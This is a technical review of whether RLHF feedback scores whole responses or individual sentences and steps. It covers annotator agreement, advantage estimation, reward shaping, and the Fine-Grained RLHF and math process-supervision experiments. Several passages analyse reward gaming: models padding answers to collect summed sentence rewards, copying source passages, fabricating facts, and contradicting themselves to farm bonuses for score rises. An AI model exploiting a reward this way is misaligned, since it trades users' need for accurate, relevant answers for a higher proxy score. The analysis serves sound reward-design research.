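| All corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One-fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Marks | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections as one weight per sentence | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| Marks as one weight per sentence | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

Marks and corrections helped about equally, with a significant difference only on METEOR. In a small human evaluation, 64% of the translations from the model trained on marks were at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65% for corrections. For the same effort, marks did better than corrections on two of the three measures and equally well on the third.

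The random marks covered about half the words in good and bad sentences alike, so they removed information about how good each sentence was as well as where its errors were. The advantage over random marks therefore doesn't by itself show that the location of an error matters. A fairer test is to replace the marks with one weight per sentence, which lost only 0.1 BLEU points. The same change to the corrections lost nothing. Even the random marks improved on the original model, so some of the gain probably came from further training on TED talks.

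Kreutzer and colleagues define a sentence's weight as the share of its words that annotators marked or corrected. Taken literally, this definition would reinforce the worst sentences most strongly. Either it is loosely worded or these gains had little to do with the annotators' judgments.

At most, the experiment shows that marking errors at the word level added little for short translations, with a small model and few examples. It doesn't show that one score is enough for a long answer. Each output was a single sentence, so a score for the whole output already narrowed the problem to a few dozen words. The equivalent for a four-paragraph reply would be a separate score for every sentence.

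### Rating one response or comparing two

Whole-response votes became standard partly because of the belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three people judged each translation by marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The researchers converted all the results into a preference for one translation or a tie, then calculated alpha.

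| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Marking errors in two translations side by side produced the highest agreement. Simply choosing the better translation was barely more consistent than marking each one separately, though its estimated cost was about a third lower on passages that averaged 32 and 72 English words. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately marked it the same way in only 27% of Chinese–English cases and 45% of English–German cases. Seeing both at once raised these figures to 68% and 79%. Part of the benefit of comparing therefore came from applying the same standard to both texts, which annotators could do while still marking individual errors.

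Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear advantage for comparisons of chatbot responses either. Their 33 graduate students rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in 720 pairs. Kappa for the preferred response was 0.38 when the researchers derived the preference from two ratings and 0.40 when students chose directly. A student's ratings and direct choice matched in 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a possible result. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the method, so a response that is hard to rate isn't necessarily hard to compare.

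By contrast, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found higher agreement with comparisons than with ratings. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. People used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranging from 10% to 81%. Comparing two items avoids this problem, but so does subtracting one person's ratings from each other, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did, which may be one reason they found so little difference.

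People can also change their whole-response votes within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 68% is not directly comparable with the 30% overlap in Kocmi and colleagues' repeated marking, because random choices between two responses would match about half the time, while random marks in a paragraph would usually not overlap.

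Ratings can be even less stable when a text gives people little to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 35.7%, but this overstates the inconsistency because more than half of those pairs differed in meaning. About 29% of the pairs with equivalent meaning had scores more than 15 points apart.

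More ratings don't necessarily cancel out this kind of noise. The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Showing long answers as claims

An interface can also break up long responses for the reader while still asking for a single overall choice. The one in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to split two responses into short claims, shows the less relevant claims in paler text, and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. The complete responses remain available. Annotators choose the more helpful response, so the unit they judge is still the whole response.

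Each of 160 people recruited online made five comparisons with ordinary text and five with the claims. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with ordinary text to 66.3% with the claims, or about one extra correct choice for every four people. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who were not completely certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Uncertain readers may benefit more because the links show them where two responses differ.

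"Accuracy" here means matching the preference already recorded in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Shi and colleagues describe that preference as the most popular vote, so the improvement shows that people agreed more often with earlier annotators. They may have read more carefully, but the earlier choices could be mistaken. The software could also have influenced people by emphasising some claims over others, a risk that Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

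The test was also fairly narrow, with only ten pairs of responses. The researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. In a smaller study with 36 people, the full interface reached 66.7%, compared with 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading. Each version had 108 choices, so the gaps were one and four choices, too small to show which feature helped.

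Shi and colleagues don't recommend the interface for judging tone, style or coherence. One participant found it useful for detailed analysis but warned that people using it could easily skip reading the text as a whole.

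## How does a judgment reach the tokens that caused it?

A reward model may score a whole answer or each of its sentences, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so some rule has to turn the scores into one number per token. In reinforcement learning that number is the advantage, and the method of estimating it determines how much of the detail in the scores is kept.

### Return and advantage

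Reinforcement learning treats writing as a series of choices. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token earns a reward $r_t$, which is often zero. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the last token, $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k.$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed an estimator for simulated walking robots that Wu and colleagues later used for language models. It builds on two expectations. The value $V(s_t)$ is the return the model can expect from a state, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the return it can expect after choosing a particular token there. The advantage is the difference:

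$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. An advantage of zero changes nothing.

The choice of unit determines the rewards $r_t$. If the whole response gets one score $R$, then $r_T = R$ and every other reward is zero. If each sentence $j$ gets a score $R_j$ and ends at token $T_j$, then $r_{T_j} = R_j$ and the tokens in between get zero. In both cases, each score is assigned to a single token, often a full stop, and the estimator has to credit the words responsible for it. The examples below ignore the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

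### Four sentences, one mistake

Suppose an answer has four equally long sentences that score +1, +1, −1 and +1, and the model's sentences score +0.5 on average. The table shows the advantages that three simple estimators would give.

| Estimator | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final score, minus the expected total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores summed to the end, minus the expected sum | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
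| The sentence's own score, minus its expected score | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

With one final score, the answer gets 2, the same as four average sentences would get, so training doesn't change the probability of any token, including the tokens in the false sentence.

Scoring each sentence can still penalize good sentences if the estimator sums the scores to the end of the response. From the start of sentence 2, the return is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, below the expected 1.5, so sentence 2 gets a penalty because a bad sentence follows it. Qiu and colleagues estimate advantages from such sums, with a weight on each sentence. Only the last estimator in the table limits the penalty to sentence 3.

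That estimator assumes, however, that no sentence affects the scores of later ones. If a wrong definition in sentence 2 led to the mistake in sentence 3, sentence 2 should share the penalty, and it would if we summed the scores from each sentence to the end of the response. If sentence 2 didn't contribute to the mistake, the penalties it wrongly receives average out over many responses, because good third sentences follow it too. But summing adds noise. Suppose sentences are independent and three-quarters of them score +1, while the rest score −1. In a 40-sentence answer, the 39 later sentences add noise with a standard deviation of about 5.4 to the first sentence's return, although a true first sentence and a false one differ by only 2 points.

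Schulman and colleagues' estimator covers both approaches and everything between them. It starts with a residual for each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward just received plus the change in what the model can expect from then on. The advantage is a fading sum of these residuals:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how far back each residual reaches. If each sentence counts as one step and $\gamma = 1$, then $\lambda = 1$ gives the sums to the end, $\lambda = 0$ gives each sentence's own score minus its expected score, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives +0.44, −0.13, −1.25 and +0.5. Schulman and colleagues show that lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but introduces bias if the value estimate is wrong, while lowering $\gamma$ introduces bias even if the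 estimate is right. They consider bias the worse problem because more data doesn't remove it.

In practice the steps are tokens, so the value estimate matters even more. If the model wrote "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide.", a perfect value estimate would drop by 1.5 at "carbon", because the sentence would then score −1 instead of the usual +0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, "carbon" would get the whole penalty and the full stop, where the reward arrives, would get none. If the value estimate instead stayed the same until the reward arrived, the full stop would get the whole penalty.

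A perfect value estimate would make sentence scores unnecessary. If the model received only one final score, equal to the sum of the four sentence scores, the expected total would start at 2 and move to 2.5, 3, 1.5 and 2 as the model wrote the four sentences. Those changes are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, the same advantages as before. Sentence scores here only make the advantages easier to estimate. How well they identify the part of the response at fault still depends on the estimator's accuracy.

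GRPO compares whole responses within a group and uses no value estimate. In *SD-GRPO*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapt it to long image descriptions by comparing each segment with the same segment in the other responses. They show that the mean squared gap between an advantage shared across the response and a segment's own advantage is $2(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the correlation between the two. If a response's score is the average of four independent and equally variable segment scores, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the gap is 1, as large as the mean squared advantage.

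This misdirected credit grows with the length of a segment, as they also argue, but the correct part of the update grows by the same factor, so length alone doesn't make the blame less accurate. A more practical limit is that segments have to match across responses. Captions for the panels of an image come in a fixed order, but the third sentences of two free-form answers may be about different things. When captions shared context across a figure, Kim and colleagues got better results from an equal blend of segment and whole-response advantages than from either alone.

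### Scoring a sentence by the change in a running score

A reward model that reads from left to right scores all the text so far, not just the latest sentence. To score one sentence, a developer can subtract the running score before it from the running score after it. Wu and colleagues did this with Perspective, an automated detector that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score. If the toxicity of a response starts at 0 and is 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.45 after each of its four sentences, the rewards are −0.05, 0, −0.55 and +0.15. The third sentence correctly gets most of the blame, but the fourth gets some credit, perhaps only because harmless text dilutes the insult before it.

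If $\Phi_j$ is the running score after sentence $j$, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\Phi_j - \Phi_{j-1}) = \Phi_n - \Phi_0.$$

The starting score $\Phi_0$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the total ranks those responses exactly as the whole-response score $\Phi_n$ does. The goal of training doesn't change.

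This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward leaves the best policy (the best way of choosing tokens) unchanged, whatever the function $\Phi$. This is because the addition lowers both $Q$ and $V$ by $\Phi(s_t)$, so the advantage stays the same. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and they traced some well-known failures of reward design to additions of other kinds.

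Suppose a developer gives a bonus for every rise in the running score but deducts nothing for a fall. A response whose score rises from 0 to 0.5 and stays there earns 0.5. A response that keeps contradicting and correcting itself, with scores of 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, earns 1.1.

Rewarding each sentence with the running score itself, rather than the change in it, causes a similar problem. Running scores of 1, 2, 1 and 2 add up to 6, while 2, 2, 2 and 1 add up to 7, so the response with the lower final score gets the higher total reward. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general version of this point. Some methods for training reasoning models reward each step with an estimate of $Q$, the expected final result after that step. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which this leads to a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a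 third of the reward range. Using the advantage of any fixed policy as the step reward avoids the problem, because advantages, like changes in a running score, add up to the original goal minus a constant.

*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes shaping with a model that predicts response length, lists two of the conditions for the shaping guarantee: the shaping term must use the same discount as the original reward, and $\Phi$ must stay fixed during training. If developers update $\Phi$ along with the language model, the guarantee no longer applies directly. If the response already has a final reward $R$, adding the changes in $\Phi$ makes the total $R + \Phi_n - \Phi_0$, which is a different goal unless $\Phi_n$ is constant. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes a method for conversations that sets $\Phi$ to zero at the start and the end, so the final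 turn gets $R$ minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the best possible policy. *RED* (2024), which rewards each token with the change in a reward model's score, uses the guarantee to argue that even an imperfect division of credit can give good results. But during training, a poor division can still slow learning or penalize the wrong sentence. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training a reward model on complete responses constrains only the total reward, so its division among tokens may mean little.

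Weighting the sentences unequally can change the goal. The example with scores of +1, +1, −1 and +1 has a total of 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its reward is 0.4. A response with scores of −1, 0, +1 and +1 has a total of only 1, but its weighted reward is 0.6, so training would favour it. Qiu and colleagues note that their reward model becomes an ordinary whole-response model if all the weights are equal. They change the goal intentionally, by letting the model learn unequal weights and fitting the weighted sum to human choices. A policy trained on those weighted rewards does not necessarily maximise the final running score.

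### When more text earns more reward

The final score limits the sum of changes in a running score, but it doesn't limit the sum of separate sentence scores. If true sentences get +1 and false ones −1, a perfect four-sentence answer scores 4, while a ten-sentence answer with two false sentences scores 6. The model also chooses the token that ends a response. If the next sentence would add 0.5 on average, the model loses that reward by stopping, so training makes stopping less probable.

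Wu and colleagues add up their sentence rewards. In one of their illustrations, a relevant sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and then either +0.5 if it is true or −0.5 if it is false, for a total of +0.8 or −0.2. With these values, an extra relevant sentence would increase the total reward on average whenever its chance of being true was above 20%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model might limit this incentive to add sentences, and a model trained to detect repetition would remove some of the padding.

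The incentive reverses if the average reward is negative. When annotators mark only errors, so that false sentences get −1 and true ones get 0, no answer can score higher than an empty one.

Token rewards can have the same effect within a single phrase. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns written criticism into training rewards by giving +1 to every token in a praised span and −1 to every token in a criticised one. Ten praised tokens in an introduction then add ten points, while a dangerous cooking temperature written as one token subtracts only one. For summaries, Wang and colleagues limit the problem by asking the automated annotator for at most two short phrases to praise and two to criticise.

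Subtracting the expected return makes the estimates less noisy but doesn't remove the incentive, because training still maximises the same total. Dividing the total by the number of sentences removes it, but then one safe sentence scores as well as a complete and accurate answer. A developer could also subtract a fixed amount from every sentence score. With the scores above, subtracting 0.5 would give an average sentence a score of zero, so only better sentences would raise the total.

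### Do early rewards count three times as much?

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for rewarding tokens directly. They compare two ways of paying the same total. In the first, each token gets its own reward when the model writes it. In the second, the model gets the sum at the end. With the value estimates held constant, a reward at token $k$ contributes to the advantage of an earlier token $t$ with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$ if it arrives immediately, and $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$ if it arrives at the end. The ratio between the two is

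$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}.$$

For $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a reward 20 tokens before the end, this factor is about 2.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that token-level feedback is nearly three times more effective for early credit assignment.

The figure depends almost entirely on the two numbers chosen, as the table shows.

| $\gamma\lambda$ | Reward 20 tokens before the end | Reward 200 tokens before the end |
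|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | About 28,500 |

The supposed benefit disappears without fading. With 0.95 and a long answer, the benefit becomes implausibly large, which mostly shows that these settings are poorly suited to final rewards. Text2Grad lists neither $\gamma$ nor $\lambda$ among its training settings, so the ratio in its experiments is unclear.

Holding the value estimates constant also removes the part of the algorithm meant to handle late rewards. If $\gamma = 1$ and the value estimate drops at the word "carbon", the residual appears at that word whether the reward comes immediately or 200 tokens later. The fading set by $\lambda$ then starts at the mistake, not at the end of the response. The ratio of 2.8 therefore applies to a value estimate that has learned nothing about what separates good responses from bad ones.

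A larger weight doesn't make a reward more informative, since it magnifies mistaken rewards as much as correct ones. Wang and colleagues' formula also leaves out a weakness of final scores. It counts only rewards from token $t$ onward, but a final score also depends on everything before $t$, so an earlier mistake can lower the reward for a good last sentence.

### Do whole-response scores contain enough information?

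Jia, Rakhlin and Xie find that a learner given only a total score for each response need not require many more scored responses than one given a score for every step. Their method looks for a function that scores each step so that the scores in every response add up as nearly as possible to the recorded total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step scores and passes the data to any algorithm that expects them. Shop prices can be worked out in a similar way from receipts that show only totals, provided there are many overlapping receipts.

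They prove that, for any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of scored responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ makes a given choice in a given state and how often that choice occurs in the data. If the number of steps doubles, a developer needs eight times as many responses to keep the bound the same. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier analyses suggested that it could be exponential.

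The result has several conditions:

- The data are fixed in advance, and the learner doesn't collect more as it improves.
- The data cover every choice that the new policies are likely to make.
- The true step rewards add up to the total, and the true reward function is among the candidates.

Coverage is the hardest condition for language models to meet. The proof has to rule out errors that cancel, such as one step scored too high and another too low by the same amount. It relies on states that the model reaches by several routes and leaves in several ways, so that errors that cancel in one response show up in another. A robot can reach the same position by many paths, but when the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that covering single choices then amounts to covering whole responses.

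The required ratio can then become enormous. If a new policy makes each token of a response 5% more probable than the old one did, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable after 100 tokens and 300 million times as probable after 400. Guarantees for step-by-step feedback depend on the same ratio, so the theory provides only weak guarantees for either method on long answers and doesn't show that whole-response scores do worse.

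The result also extends to choices between two responses, with an extra factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$ in the error, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which judges almost always pick a response that is far better than the other, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

Whole-response scores can also be much worse than step scores if the learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find that whole-response scores are nearly as good as long as some fixed set of data could cover all the policies under consideration. But they also construct two-step tasks where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. With a score for each step, it grows only with $d^2$.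 These tasks are hard because of the shape of the reward, not their length. Solving them is as hard as finding the peak of a function that can stay flat until the learner gets close, so most totals give the learner almost no information. Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may never collect the data that would correct the reward model.

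Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step feedback in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the totals. One experiment with small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is compatible with this. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 33.1% before training to 63.7% with step rewards alone and 53.8% with final-answer rewards alone. An algorithm that handled late rewards badly could produce that gap even if the final answers contained all the necessary information. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the share of step reward, as a mixture of 10% step reward and 90% final reward reached only 49.3%.

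Step rewards can also fail. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward reasoning by sentence, by line and by marked step, using automated judges, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal on any of three model sizes. *PRPO* (2026) reports that training on step rewards alone can make a model collapse, and hypothesizes that fluctuating step rewards push the model in conflicting directions.

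## Does judging parts train a better model than judging whole answers?

The best-known experiment on this question is Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. It compared training methods on two tasks. In the first, a model learned to avoid toxic language, and the methods differed mainly in whether the reward came after every sentence or once at the end. In the second, a model learned to answer questions, and the methods differed in both the unit of feedback and the kinds of error it covered.

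### Toxic language

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, prompts from a collection of 100,000 that tend to make it produce toxic text. They limited each continuation to 48 tokens, enough for two or three sentences. In one version, each continuation received a single reward of 1 minus its toxicity score from Perspective. In the other, the reward for each sentence was the drop in that score since the previous sentence, which leaves the goal of training unchanged. In both cases, Perspective scored all the text so far, so the test varies the unit rewarded but not the unit judged.

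| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest score among four continuations, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger version of GPT-2 predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards, although they required more calls to Perspective.

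The researchers tuned each version separately, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was three times as strong with the single reward. They note that a stronger penalty lowers perplexity but raises toxicity. They chose the settings to make the two versions about equally fluent, but the single-reward version still ended up less fluent. A weaker penalty would probably have made it less toxic but even less fluent.

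The setting for $\lambda$, which controls how far back a reward reaches, is a bigger concern. The researchers tried 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and the single reward worked best at 0.99. Even at 0.99, if the value estimate has learned nothing useful, a reward on the last of 48 tokens reaches the first with only 62% of its weight. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would have removed this fading, so the experiment may understate how well a single reward can work.

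### Three kinds of error in longer answers

For the second task, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. They fine-tuned T5-large, another small model, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then collected feedback on its answers to 2,853 other training questions, and to 500 development questions for checking the reward models.

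Fifteen crowdworkers, selected with a qualification test, marked errors in one answer per question. They first looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, then checked the remaining text against the passages for false or unverifiable statements. A statement that was both irrelevant and false therefore counted only as irrelevant. The workers also identified the passage sentences containing information that the answer had left out, and rewrote the answer to fix its flaws. About three-quarters of the marks concerned relevance, repetition or coherence, and three-quarters of the answers were incomplete.

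Two workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. Three-quarters of answers were incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time, which means the 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

Each kind of error got its own reward model. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 or −1, and the factual model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learned from pairs of answers. The reward for token $t$ combines all three:

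$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $L_k$ is the number of segments, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. A comma may therefore receive a relevance reward, and the last full stop receives all three rewards. The final term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

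The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The equal weights for relevance and completeness do not give them equal influence, because relevance is scored once per sub-sentence and completeness once per answer. Turning one relevant sub-sentence into an irrelevant one lowers the reward by 0.6 points, and the completeness score would have to rise by 2 to offset that. Average completeness scores in the experiment ranged only from about −0.2 to 0.7.

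### How much better were the answers?

For comparison, the same workers judged four whole answers to each question in pairs, and their preferences trained a single reward model for ordinary RLHF.

On 200 test questions, the workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained on part rewards. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and equally complete in 71%. For overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with 45% ties.

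The overall preference was 61 wins to 49 losses. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear nearly 30% of the time. The completeness result, 39 wins to 19, is much less likely to be chance. The experiment shows that training on specific errors reduced those errors, but it gives only weak evidence that people liked the answers more. The workers had also supplied the training feedback, so they were already used to looking for these errors.

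The model trained on part rewards also did better on automatic scores. The factual reward model accepted 74.9% of sentences from the starting model, 78.1% after training on whole-answer votes and 81.6% after training on part rewards. However, only the last model was trained against this reward model, which gives it an advantage. For relevance, the share of acceptable sub-sentences stayed at 51.3% with part rewards but fell to 48.2% with whole-answer votes.

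Wu and colleagues also trained another model on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Each answer took about 15 minutes to write. The model trained on part rewards was more factual than the one trained on human answers, and it gave the more complete answer in 22% of cases, against 17% for the other model.

### What happens when a reward is missing

The three rewards conflict. During training, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Background information can make an answer more complete but less relevant. The researchers removed the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed.

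| Rewards used | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factual reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

The lengths are presumably in tokens, since the limit was 200 tokens. Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. It had an incentive to add text because the sentence rewards were summed. With 77% of sentences accepted as factual, an extra sentence earned about 0.27 points on average. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness reward, its answers were concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information.

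Changing the weights had milder effects of the same kind. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average length from 75 to 110 and the share of factual sentences from 76% to 86%, but cut the share of relevant sub-sentences from 64% to 43%. Separate rewards let a developer choose this balance instead of leaving it to each annotator, as a single vote does. *Bone Soups* (2025) reuses the dataset and reward models for a method that adjusts the balance by merging trained models.

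A relevance reward doesn't always make much difference. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes training with another method, FactGRPO, with and without its relevance reward. Scores for long answers differed by less than two points.

### What the question-answering test leaves open

Wu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the reward models. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the model trained on overall preferences did so in 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific flaw.

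The two figures come from different kinds of pairs, though. People chose the preferred answer in the preference pairs. For the completeness pairs, a program used the workers' corrected answers to find the passage sentences that mattered, then ranked other answers by how well they covered those sentences. A program's consistent rule may be easier for a reward model to learn than the votes of 15 people. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) also shows, in experiments on the same dataset, that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model.

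Besides smaller units and extra reward models, the part-reward system benefited from named error types and tuned weights. A fairer comparison would keep the three error types but give the whole answer one score for each. An even simpler one would add up the existing part scores and give the total as a reward at the last token. Wu and colleagues ran neither, so the better answers could come entirely from asking more specific questions about errors. *FoRAG* (2024) treats the unit an automated judge evaluates and the unit rewarded as separate choices, but only for factual accuracy. *ALaRM* (2024) uses Wu and colleagues' reward models alongside a reward for the whole answer.

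The answers were also short, at around 100 tokens, and came from a small model that was given the relevant passages. A reply of several pages would contain more for part rewards to locate, but also more repetition and more links between distant sentences.

### Steps in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner comparison, because a solution has a final answer to check and steps to judge. Outcome feedback rewards the final answer, while process feedback rewards the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters.

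Human annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution, a step that was wrong or that had to be undone before the solution could succeed. They counted all earlier steps as correct and everything from the mistake onward as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. A step-trained reward model used these labels, while an outcome-trained one used only whether each solution reached the right answer. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

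| Training and selection | Wrong answer (%) | Faulty step despite right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, outcome-trained reward model chooses | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, step-trained reward model chooses | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome-trained model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
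| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step-trained model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In every row, the system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one. In the last two rows, the reward model used in training also selected the solution.

Step labels made almost no difference in the direct comparisons. The gap between 14.8% and 14.1% is about nine problems out of 1,319, and the differences in faulty steps are smaller than the disagreement between raters. The step-trained reward model also started as a copy of the outcome-trained one, so the two shared most of their training. The larger difference in the first two rows is between learning from final answers and imitating complete human solutions, so it doesn't measure the effect of judging steps instead of whole answers.

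Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the similarity. The outcome-trained model's scores for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses this effect. It has a model check each step before predicting whether the final answer is right, and rewards only the prediction.

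### More labels and harder problems

Step labels did much better in a larger experiment at OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Annotators labelled steps positive, negative or neutral, and nearly always stopped at the first negative one. Most of the solutions were wrong ones that the current reward model had rated highly, chosen because labels on them would improve the model most.

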